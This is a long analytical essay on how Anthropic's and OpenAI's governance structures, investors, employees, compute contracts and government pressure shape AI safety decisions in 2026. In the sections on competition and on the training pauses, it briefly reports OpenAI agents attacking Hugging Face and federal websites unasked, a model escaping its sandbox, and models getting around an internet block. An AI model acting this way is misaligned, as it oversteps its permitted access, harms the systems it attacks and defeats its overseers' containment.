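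About a third of Anthropic's stock is Class N and has no general vote. By Lichtenberg's figures, 10% of the rest is about 1.1 billion shares, roughly as many as Anthropic sold in its public offering. Those shares would cost more than $90 billion at the offering price. Investors who first bought in November 2026 could not qualify until November 2027. Sharma's list of those who can enforce the agreement doesn't include members of the public, whom the trust is supposed to serve.

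### Who could stop Anthropic from backing a costly law

If Anthropic's board endorsed a law that would cost the company $2 billion a year, and the share price fell sharply, ordinary shareholders could sell their shares or sue, though they would be very unlikely to win. They could also propose that the company withdraw its support for the law, but the founders could defeat the proposal on their own, and Amazon and Google could not vote on it.

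The founders would have better options. They could replace the three directors they control, and Dario Amodei could put little effort into campaigning for the law unless the board insisted. But they could dismiss the trust's directors only if the trustees agreed or if they had enough support from employees to overrule the trust.

The trustees could remove the directors they elect for endorsing a law the trustees considered harmful, or for dropping support for a good law after the share price fell. The prospectus gives the trust general authority to remove these directors, so it would not have to wait for the next annual meeting or prove wrongdoing.

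The board could easily justify the endorsement. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) lists as the second of its five aims that AI safety should become "a universal practice backstopped by law". A director who wants to support regulation could cite this aim, because the company published it as part of its own account of the public benefit.

It would not force the board to support any particular bill, though. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) reports that experts think Anthropic has wide leeway in how it measures whether it benefits society. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the real test would come when the public benefit became costly.

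Outside investors therefore have no formal way to stop Anthropic from backing the law. They could influence the company only through the share price, and a fall in the price would also hurt employees who own stock, who hold the Class E votes.

### OpenAI's capped profits and the 2023 board crisis

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and found that it could not raise enough money through donations. In 2019 it created a subsidiary that could take investment but capped investors' returns. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in. Anything above the caps would go to the nonprofit, whose board controlled the subsidiary and owed its duty to the nonprofit's mission.

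Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold financial stakes, and those with stakes could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. OpenAI warned investors that it would be wise to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". Microsoft later invested about $13 billion without getting a seat on the board.

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Microsoft, which had learned of the decision only shortly before the public did, offered to hire Altman and any staff who wanted to follow him. Nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to go. Within five days the board agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left.

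The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, and no court or shareholder vote reversed them. They lost because staff threatened to leave, and without them the company would have been worth very little and could have done nothing for the mission. Many employees also had money at stake. Investors had been about to buy staff shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the crisis put the sale in doubt. But loyalty to Altman and anger at the board's poor explanation would also explain the revolt, so it is unclear how much the money mattered.

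It is also unclear how far the dismissal was about safety. A law firm hired by the new board concluded in March 2024 that the cause was a breakdown in trust, not concern about product safety or the pace of development. The firm reported to a board that had taken Altman back, so its conclusion deserves some caution, but it weakens the popular story that a safety-minded board stopped a reckless chief executive.

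One of the disputes beforehand involved a regulator. Helen Toner, a director whose duty was to humanity, had co-written an academic paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's. The New York Times reported that Altman had complained to her about it and had told colleagues that such criticism was dangerous to the company while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating it.

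### What investors wanted and what the attorneys general required

Investors then made some of their funding conditional on OpenAI changing its structure. Those who put in $6.6 billion in October 2024 could ask for it back if OpenAI did not restructure within two years. The Japanese technology investor SoftBank led a round of up to $40 billion in 2025 and could cut it to as little as $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of that year. These terms are much better evidence of investor pressure than a falling share price, because the investors wrote the demand into their contracts.

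OpenAI announced in December 2024 that it planned to become a public benefit corporation that its nonprofit would no longer control. State attorneys general supervise charities, so OpenAI needed to satisfy Kathy Jennings of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and Rob Bonta of California, where it is based. In May 2025, after talks with both offices, OpenAI said the nonprofit would keep control.

The restructuring closed on 28 October 2025. Investors exchanged their capped returns for ordinary shares with no limit on profits, and the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company. Investors got the financial change they wanted, and the attorneys general secured these conditions:

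- The Foundation alone appoints OpenAI's directors, and it can remove them at any time.
- On matters of safety and security, the directors must consider only the mission and not shareholders' financial interests.
- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order OpenAI to reduce a risk, and can stop the release of a model even if the company's own safety thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but not on the company's, whose meetings he attends as an observer.
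- OpenAI must notify the attorneys general before making significant changes to its governance.

Under the condition on safety, OpenAI's directors aren't supposed to give profit any weight in a decision about a dangerous model. This is stricter than ordinary public benefit law, under which Anthropic's directors could still give profit a lot of weight in such a decision.

Fried doubts that the conditions changed much. He told Gioino that the directors are no more constrained than they were in 2023, that Altman had chosen the current board, and that nearly every director of the Foundation also sits on the company's board. A director on both boards who wanted the Foundation to overrule the company would usually be opposing decisions he had helped make. Kolter's committee is the main exception, because its chair has no vote on the company's board and doesn't have to defend that board's decisions.

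### Musk's lawsuit and the delayed listing

On 18 May 2026 a federal jury ruled against Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI, in his lawsuit over its charitable mission. Former directors had testified that Altman misled them. The verdict removed a threat to the new structure, but the jury did not decide whether the Foundation protects the public well.

Three weeks later OpenAI announced that it had confidentially filed a prospectus. In a statement of 8 June, quoted in *Anthropic IPO Preview*, it said that it had not decided when to list and warned that "it may be a while". The delay means Altman does not have to publish quarterly results yet.

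A listing could also put the Foundation's powers at risk. Fried told Gioino he would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to change the 2025 agreement if its structure made it hard to sell shares at a good price. Investors in 2024 and 2025 demanded a new structure before committing all their money, so buyers in a public offering might also demand changes. Anthropic's offering is evidence against this risk, because it raised a record sum despite the limits on its shareholders' power.

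### Fried and Reiter's criticism

Most critics expect bodies like the trust and the Foundation to do too little, because a company that needs money from investors has to avoid annoying them. Fried and Reiter argue that these bodies might also do too much. They call such trustees and nonprofit directors "agents without principals", meaning that nobody can replace them for doing the job badly. A company also can't easily reward them for doing it well, since nobody can measure benefit to humanity the way accountants measure profit.

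The main example is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought it in 2000, it agreed to a separate board of independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. For two decades the two sides settled their conflicts in private. In July 2021, against Unilever's wishes, the directors announced that they would not renew the licence of the company that sold the ice cream in Israel.

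Several American states sold their Unilever securities in response, and an activist investor bought into the company. In 2022 Unilever overrode the directors and gave the Israeli licensee the permanent right to sell Ben & Jerry's in Israel and the territories it controls. The directors had cost Unilever's investors money and brought about the opposite of what they themselves wanted. Fried and Reiter call this "double trouble" and see the same pattern at OpenAI, where the board nearly destroyed the investors' stake, Altman came back stronger, and researchers who cared most about safety left to start companies that could compete with OpenAI.

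The evidence has obvious weaknesses. Gioino reports that Unilever lost $20 billion to $26 billion in market value in the months after the announcement, including an 8% fall in the share price in the first week. But Unilever warned that same week that rising costs would reduce its profit margins, so the dispute can't explain the whole fall. OpenAI's investors were at risk for five days, but the company's value then rose from about $86 billion to $500 billion in two years. Nobody knows whether the safety researchers would have stayed if the board had not removed Altman.

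These bodies also have some accountability, despite the claim that they answer to no one. The Foundation answers to two attorneys general, who have stopped one plan to remove its control. Anthropic's trustees answer to one another each year when their terms expire, and the founders and staff can overrule them. Fried and Reiter accept the point about Anthropic and regard its kill switch as an improvement for investors, but they concede that the switch makes the trustees more likely to do too little.

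Their broader argument supports regulation. If only one or two developers have such guardians, competitors without them will take the profitable business that the careful companies give up. Fried and Reiter therefore warn regulators not to count on companies to install guardians voluntarily. Neither Ilya Sutskever nor Mira Murati adopted the structure when they left senior roles at OpenAI to found their own companies. A law that covers every developer wouldn't leave that business to less careful competitors, so trustees who take their mission seriously have a reason to want one.

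### Founders and staff against the trustees

Roberto Tallarita, a law professor at Harvard, is among the critics who expect these bodies to do too little. Shortly after OpenAI's crisis, he wrote that even creative governance structures "will struggle to tame the profit motive". *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure* (Frazier, 2026) introduces a November 2026 podcast in which he discussed Anthropic's prospectus, including what would make a commitment to safety last when it conflicts with profit. He has pointed out that the founders and staff could side against the trustees.

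That would be a problem because Anthropic's structure guards mostly against outside pressure. It denies public shareholders control and gives the business partners no general vote, but it relies on the founders and employees, who own a great deal of stock, to share the trustees' view of the mission. Each founder's 240 million shares were worth about $20 billion at the offering price, so a law that cut Anthropic's value by 5% would reduce each founder's wealth by about $1 billion, before any donations. Fried and Reiter cite a 2025 note in the Harvard Law Review that describes employees paid in stock as "superstakeholders" who will care more about profit than the social mission.

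OpenAI's staff had no formal power over the board but won by threatening to leave. Anthropic's employees could make the same threat, and they also have votes. If they joined the founders against the trustees, the trust would probably lose even faster than OpenAI's directors did.

The founders and staff might instead be the mission's strongest defenders. Several founders left OpenAI partly over disagreements about safety, and many employees joined Anthropic because of its reputation for taking safety seriously. If future trustees became timid or wanted faster growth, the founders could use the same power to protect the mission. The structure depends on the founders and staff continuing to care about safety, though their growing wealth gives them a reason to care less.

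### What each body can do about lobbying

The OpenAI Foundation has more formal power than its counterpart at Anthropic. It could tell OpenAI's directors to stop opposing state safety laws and replace any who refused. Its safety committee probably could not, because the committee's authority covers the company's models and safety practices. The attorneys general required OpenAI's directors to ignore profit when they make decisions about safety. Someone could argue that this condition applies to fighting a safety bill, but the attorneys general wrote it with the company's own conduct in mind, and no one appears to have tested the argument.

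The Foundation's board could make OpenAI dismiss its president, Greg Brockman, but it has no authority over his personal donations to Leading the Future. As a charity, the Foundation may not support candidates and can do only limited lobbying, but those restrictions don't apply to the company it controls.

The nonprofit's directors could have intervened in October 2025, when Nathan Calvin of Encode, a small advocacy group, said that OpenAI had used its lawsuit with Musk to subpoena his private messages about California's safety bill, SB 53. OpenAI defended the subpoena as a legitimate way to find out who was funding its critics. One of its senior employees publicly criticised the company, but the directors made no public comment.

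The trust influences Anthropic's lobbying indirectly. Trustees choose directors and advise the board and company leaders, as Anthropic explained when Cuéllar joined. They also write a closing commentary for the annual Public Benefit Report, where they could publicly criticise the company's political work. They have no separate veto over donations or positions on bills. Anthropic has not said whether the trustees were involved in its $20 million gift to Public First, and the trust doesn't have to publish its decisions, so the public would not see any advice given privately.

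The clearest political restriction in Anthropic's structure is on its new Public Benefit Fund and doesn't involve the trust. In October the company promised 5% of its shares to the fund, and Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) rules out using that stock for lobbying or political giving in any country. At the offering price the shares were worth about $70 billion, some 3,500 times the gift to Public First. Anthropic owns the fund outright and chose not to make it a charity, so the ban is a company promise, whereas the OpenAI Foundation is bound by legal conditions. The ban covers only the fund's shares, so Anthropic can still spend its cash on politics.

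## Other pressures that could explain the same behaviour

Anthropic's trustees and OpenAI's Foundation can overrule shareholders, but they can't stop a rival from launching a better model, make engineers stay, cancel a computing contract or refuse a government order. If these pressures matter more than pressure from investors, a developer with powerless shareholders would still rush out products and resist rules that slowed it down.

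### Amoral drift

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 Harvard Law Review chapter, makes the most developed case for this view. It starts from Hart and Zingales's 2017 model of why listed companies abandon their social aims. In the model, shareholders care about harm to others only as far as they feel responsible for it.

Suppose a company has 100 million shares worth $100 each. A bidder offers $110 a share and plans to raise profits in a way that does $4 billion of harm to outsiders. A sole owner who cared half as much about a stranger's dollar as about his own would weigh a gain of $1 billion against $2 billion of harm, and refuse. A shareholder who cares as much about strangers but owns only 100 shares gains $1,000 by selling. If her shares have a one in ten million chance of deciding the outcome, the harm counts for only $200 in her decision, so she sells. Other small shareholders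 reason the same way, and the bid succeeds even if most of them would rather it failed.

Directors who want to keep their jobs adopt the harmful policy before a bidder can, so the bidder has nothing to gain. Hart and Zingales say many directors also believe they have a legal duty to maximise shareholder value, so they may adopt such a policy even when nobody is bidding. A founder can resist by writing the social aim into the charter, keeping extra votes or installing a board like a charitable foundation's. Anthropic and OpenAI have both taken steps like these. Nobody can buy control of either company against the wishes of the people who choose its directors, so the threat of a takeover can't be causing them to drift from their social aims.

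The Harvard chapter focuses instead on employees and suppliers who own shares, whom it calls "superstakeholders". Staff on a fixed salary usually prefer a stable company, because they lose their jobs if it fails and gain little if it does extremely well. Shares give them a reason to take bigger risks. The valuation at which OpenAI's staff could sell their shares rose from $29 billion to $80 billion in about a year. Superstakeholders also have more power than ordinary investors, who can only vote, sue or sell. Altman once said that losing Microsoft's servers would effectively paralyse OpenAI. On this account, the directors who dismissed him in 2023 had protected themselves against ordinary investors rather than superstakeholders.

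The chapter acknowledges that it can only speculate about what happened inside OpenAI. It also calls traditional shareholders a "virtually nonexistent threat", which is hard to reconcile with the investors who later made billions of dollars conditional on OpenAI's restructuring. Superstakeholders are still shareholders who want what other owners want and have better ways of getting it, so under this theory the pressure still comes from the profit motive, even though different people apply it.

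### What each cause predicts

Other possible causes have less to do with owners. They often lead to the same behaviour as shareholder pressure, but in some cases they would lead to different behaviour.

| Cause | What it predicts | What shareholder pressure predicts instead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Competition between developers | A company won't slow down alone but accepts a limit that also binds its rivals | Opposition to both, if a limit on everyone reduces the industry's profits |
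| Employees' share wealth | Staff resist costly caution, even in a private company | Resistance depends mainly on outside investors |
| Computing contracts | Resistance grows with the payments a company owes, whoever controls it | Resistance falls when investors lose control |
| Leaders' beliefs | Companies with similar finances behave differently | Such companies behave alike |
| Government power | Companies give way to officials, whatever their ownership | Companies give way only when refusing would cost shareholders more |

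These causes can also reinforce one another. For example, a developer that orders more computers because it fears a rival then needs investors to pay for them.

### Competition and the call to slow down

In September, two months before Anthropic's listing, Amodei (2026) warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives could cause a race to the bottom on safety. He gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because models increasingly helped to build their successors (recursive self-improvement). The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI start-up Hugging Face. Amodei feared that a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

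Amodei's plan had three steps. Developers would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would then seek a wider agreement that included authoritarian countries. The first step was the only one Anthropic committed to taking without waiting for others. He argued that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

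Altman faced the same problem at OpenAI. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that he told staff he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rivals, though agreement could be difficult. In November he called the rivalry a "race dynamic in the fog of war", according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026).

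*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) allows a rough measure of how much competition matters. It proposes a law requiring risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators. The law would also make developers wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to build the next one. Anthropic, where Amodei is chief executive, will voluntarily try a wait of only 14 days. He therefore wants a wait for all developers that is four to six times as long as the one his company has adopted.

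Shareholder pressure could produce the same gap, because a company that falls behind its rivals also loses value. But investors with shares across the industry would have reason to dislike a limit on every company, and AI-linked shares did fall after the September calls for a slowdown. Amodei still asked for a law that would let the government block dangerous models. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Altman and Musk responded favourably to Amodei's first proposal. Competition explains this moderately better than shareholder pressure does. The evidence would be stronger if any of them had given something up to get such a law passed.

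Karpf observes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown. A slowdown that keeps every company in its place benefits the leader most. Altman's support for a slowdown counts a little against this explanation, since Karpf thinks OpenAI was behind Anthropic at the time. But Altman had his own reasons to welcome one after OpenAI's agents caused the incident that alarmed everyone.

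### Employees with a great deal to lose

Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion in shares, according to NPR, or about $44 million each on average. Staff other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their shares on the first day of trading, so most of their wealth still depended on the share price. A 14% fall would cost employees an average of about $6 million each.

Employees who spoke out in 2026 mostly wanted more caution. If this wealth dominated their decisions, they should have been its main opponents. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic over safety in September and later spoke at a protest outside its headquarters. Altman talked of a pause after resignations at OpenAI and warnings from former researchers. Later in September, OpenAI also held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because of researchers' concerns, according to *OpenAI delays latest model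 over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026).

Amodei thinks the job market can push companies toward safety. When recruits choose Anthropic over another company, he asks them to tell that company which of Anthropic's responsible practices persuaded them. He says the other company then becomes much more interested in the practice. He has an obvious interest in saying this, but it is plausible because a few researchers in the industry are so hard to replace.

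The events of 2026 are therefore moderate evidence against the idea that share wealth makes staff an obstacle to safety. They don't refute it, because employees who want to go faster have little reason to resign or protest. Anthropic's staff also didn't have to choose between safety and money in November, when the share price rose after the company announced a delay. Employees could also vote with the founders to dissolve the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but NPR reports that all seven founders would have to agree.

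The Harvard chapter suggests paying staff more shares if the company meets safety goals and fewer if accidents happen. It says this is difficult because safety is hard to measure, and an award based on three years' results can't reflect a danger that appears after ten.

### Computers already on order

Anthropic has committed to spend $895 billion over roughly two decades. Rijo reports that about $121.3 billion of this is for Google's cloud services, up from $114.5 billion in the prospectus filed a week earlier. The total averages about $45 billion a year over twenty years, or two-thirds of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. Anthropic would still owe this money if the trustees took over the whole board and shareholders lost every vote.

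Contracts of this size give a company a strong reason to oppose any rule that would interrupt sales, but less reason to oppose a pause in training, because it can often use the same computers to serve customers. Anthropic was short of computing power in the third quarter and had to rent more at high prices. OpenAI had so many people using its Astra model in September that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, according to Siddiqui. A company with more demand than it can serve might lose little revenue by training less, at least for a few weeks.

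The training delays at both companies are therefore compatible with heavy computing commitments. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. This pause is a better test of the commitments' influence, because it could reduce Anthropic's sales while the company still had to pay its bills. If the pause lasts, it will be fairly good evidence that these contracts don't yet determine Anthropic's decisions.

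The commitments are also partly a product of shareholder pressure. Anthropic chose to sign them, and could only because investors and suppliers expected very fast growth. But once it has signed, it still owes the payments even if its investors become more patient, and they can help only by giving it more money to meet them.

### The Pentagon dispute

In February 2026 Anthropic and the Department of Defense clashed over military uses of Claude. Anthropic wanted assurances that the department would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk, as The Next Web recounts in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). A company with this designation can also lose business with defence contractors.

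Anthropic went to court, and in August a federal court in California found that a designation parallel to the Pentagon's was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. But in September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk.

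OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon as Anthropic's talks collapsed. Altman said the agreement included limits on domestic surveillance and the use of force, so the two companies may have been closer in principle than the government's treatment of them suggests. But only Anthropic refused the government's terms and accepted the consequences.

In *The Inverted Benefit Corporation*, Andrew Muchin Goldblatt of UCLA treats the dispute as a stress test of corporate structure and concludes that "leadership conviction, not corporate form" made the difference between OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI had more elaborate protections for its mission than Anthropic but did not visibly resist, while Anthropic had a leader willing to risk the business.

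He also gives a legal reason why OpenAI's corporate form did so little. Delaware designed the public benefit corporation for businesses that start with profit and add a public purpose, so the law protects directors who give up some profit for that purpose. Because OpenAI started with a mission and added profit, the same protection now covers directors who move away from the mission, and no clear standard exists for judging when they have gone too far.

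The comparison is strong evidence that a mission-protecting structure is not enough to make a company stand up to the government. Both companies were privately held public benefit corporations at the time and depended on outside investors, so neither legal form nor a stock-market listing explains why they acted differently. The comparison also suggests that leaders' beliefs explain the difference better than a simple version of shareholder pressure, which would have led both companies to keep an important customer happy.

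This case is weaker evidence that corporate form doesn't matter at all. Goldblatt infers the leaders' conviction largely from their actions, and other differences could have produced the same result. Anthropic had recruited many employees who cared about safety and might have left if it had given in, and its reputation for caution helps it sell to businesses. The Pentagon contract was worth at most $200 million, although the designation put much more at risk. Amodei's conviction may also have mattered only because Anthropic's investors lacked the power to replace him. At a company whose shareholders choose the whole board, an equally determined chief executive might have lost the job.

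Government power explains OpenAI's response better than Anthropic's, but Anthropic gave way to the export controls in June. Officials evidently have more power over a developer when they can restrict its sales to all customers than when they threaten to buy from a competitor instead. A chief executive's beliefs can influence the developer's response more in the second case.

### OpenAI's pauses and Anthropic's delay

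OpenAI, a private company, and Anthropic, a newly listed one, both slowed some of their work in the second half of 2026. Heath (2026) reported on 18 August, in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, that OpenAI first paused some frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, an isolated test environment. Axios put the pause at two weeks in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (August 2026). Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, dates the first halt to July, after the Hugging Face attack became public.

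The second halt ended on 1 October after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). OpenAI then barred internet access during frontier training, as described in KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

| Developer | Announced | What it stopped | Length | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, private | August | Some frontier training | Two weeks | A model escaped its sandbox |
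| OpenAI, private | September | Training of its most advanced models | 11 days | Experimental models got around an internet block |
| OpenAI, private | September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Not fixed in advance | The model did not meet OpenAI's safety standard |
| Anthropic, listed | 30 November | Training of its next model | At least six weeks | Better security and alignment |

OpenAI's pauses mostly followed incidents in which the government had a direct interest. OpenAI's agents had accessed federal websites in unauthorised ways, and the company had to warn the agencies involved. It held back GPT-6.1 Astra the day before AI executives were due to meet Trump. Fear of officials could therefore explain some of this caution. But Trump was not asking for caution. According to Condon, he had told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Alarm among OpenAI's own leaders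 and researchers explains the pauses at least as well as fear of officials does.

Amodei said that no incident had prompted Anthropic to delay training its latest AI model. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, quotes him as saying the company wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders from the teams that build its models. Nolan reports that the company may extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January.

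Anthropic announced a longer delay than OpenAI only eleven days after its shares began trading, although no accident had forced it to. This is moderate evidence that going public does not immediately make developers less willing to slow down, since such an effect should have made Anthropic more reluctant than OpenAI. It also supports leaders' beliefs as an explanation, because Amodei had argued for a slower pace before the listing and then acted on that argument. The effect of a listing could still appear later, after several disappointing quarters.

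### What investors did, and what the delay cost

The delay is less impressive because investors did not punish it. *Anthropic Tumbles 9%, Trades Below IPO Price Despite Canaccord's $135 Target* (Moadel, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares had fallen 9% on 24 November and traded below the $83 offering price. On the day of Amodei's announcement they closed at $106.45, their highest close until then. *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승* (정, 2026) reports that the 15.86% rise added $190 billion to the company's market value.

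The Nasdaq rose only 1.45% that day, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026), so the general market explains little of the gain. Several other things might explain it. The shares had already jumped about 11% on the previous trading day, before the announcement, and 정 suggests that bargain hunters were buying after the earlier fall. Reuters had also reported that Anthropic had found weaknesses in encryption, which investors could take as a sign of its models' growing capability. More news about cryptography followed that week, and the shares reached $123.18 on 3 December, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026).

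Analysts stayed optimistic, according to *Zweistelliger Anstieg* (2026), and no large investor appears to have publicly asked Anthropic to reverse the decision. The reaction is poor evidence that investors reward safety, because nobody can separate the effect of the delay from that of the encryption news.

Investors may also have noticed that the delay would change little. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled how long it would postpone dangerous AI capabilities, and the median estimate was only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Every two or three weeks of postponed training would delay those capabilities by only about one day, because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

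The 14-day wait between finishing a model and using it to build the next could matter more. If Anthropic kept to it throughout AI's takeover of AI research, the group expects it to delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks, and of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These forecasts are very uncertain, but they suggest that Anthropic gave up fairly little by choosing this form of caution, so the choice is weak evidence about what its leaders would do if safety required a large sacrifice.

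At the Nasdaq on 19 November, Amodei said that Anthropic would take as long as it needed to be confident that its systems were safe, and added, "We will not bend to either business nor political pressure." The Pentagon dispute lends some credibility to his promise to resist political pressure. His promise to resist business pressure has had no comparable test, because the share price rose when he first acted on it.

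Many people who work on AI safety don't believe him. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), published by Fortune on 28 November, describes the split. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". On the day of the listing, more than 100 people had protested outside Anthropic's headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement. Former employees also told Fortune that the company had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. Anthropic replied that it remained true to its vision and was trying to get companies to compete on safety.

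The critics mainly complain that Anthropic is speeding up the race toward AI that improves itself. Coxon resigned over safety two months before the public could buy shares, so the listing can't have started the safety concerns. The complaint fits competition better than stock market pressure, though private investors and the prospect of a listing could have pushed the company in the same direction.
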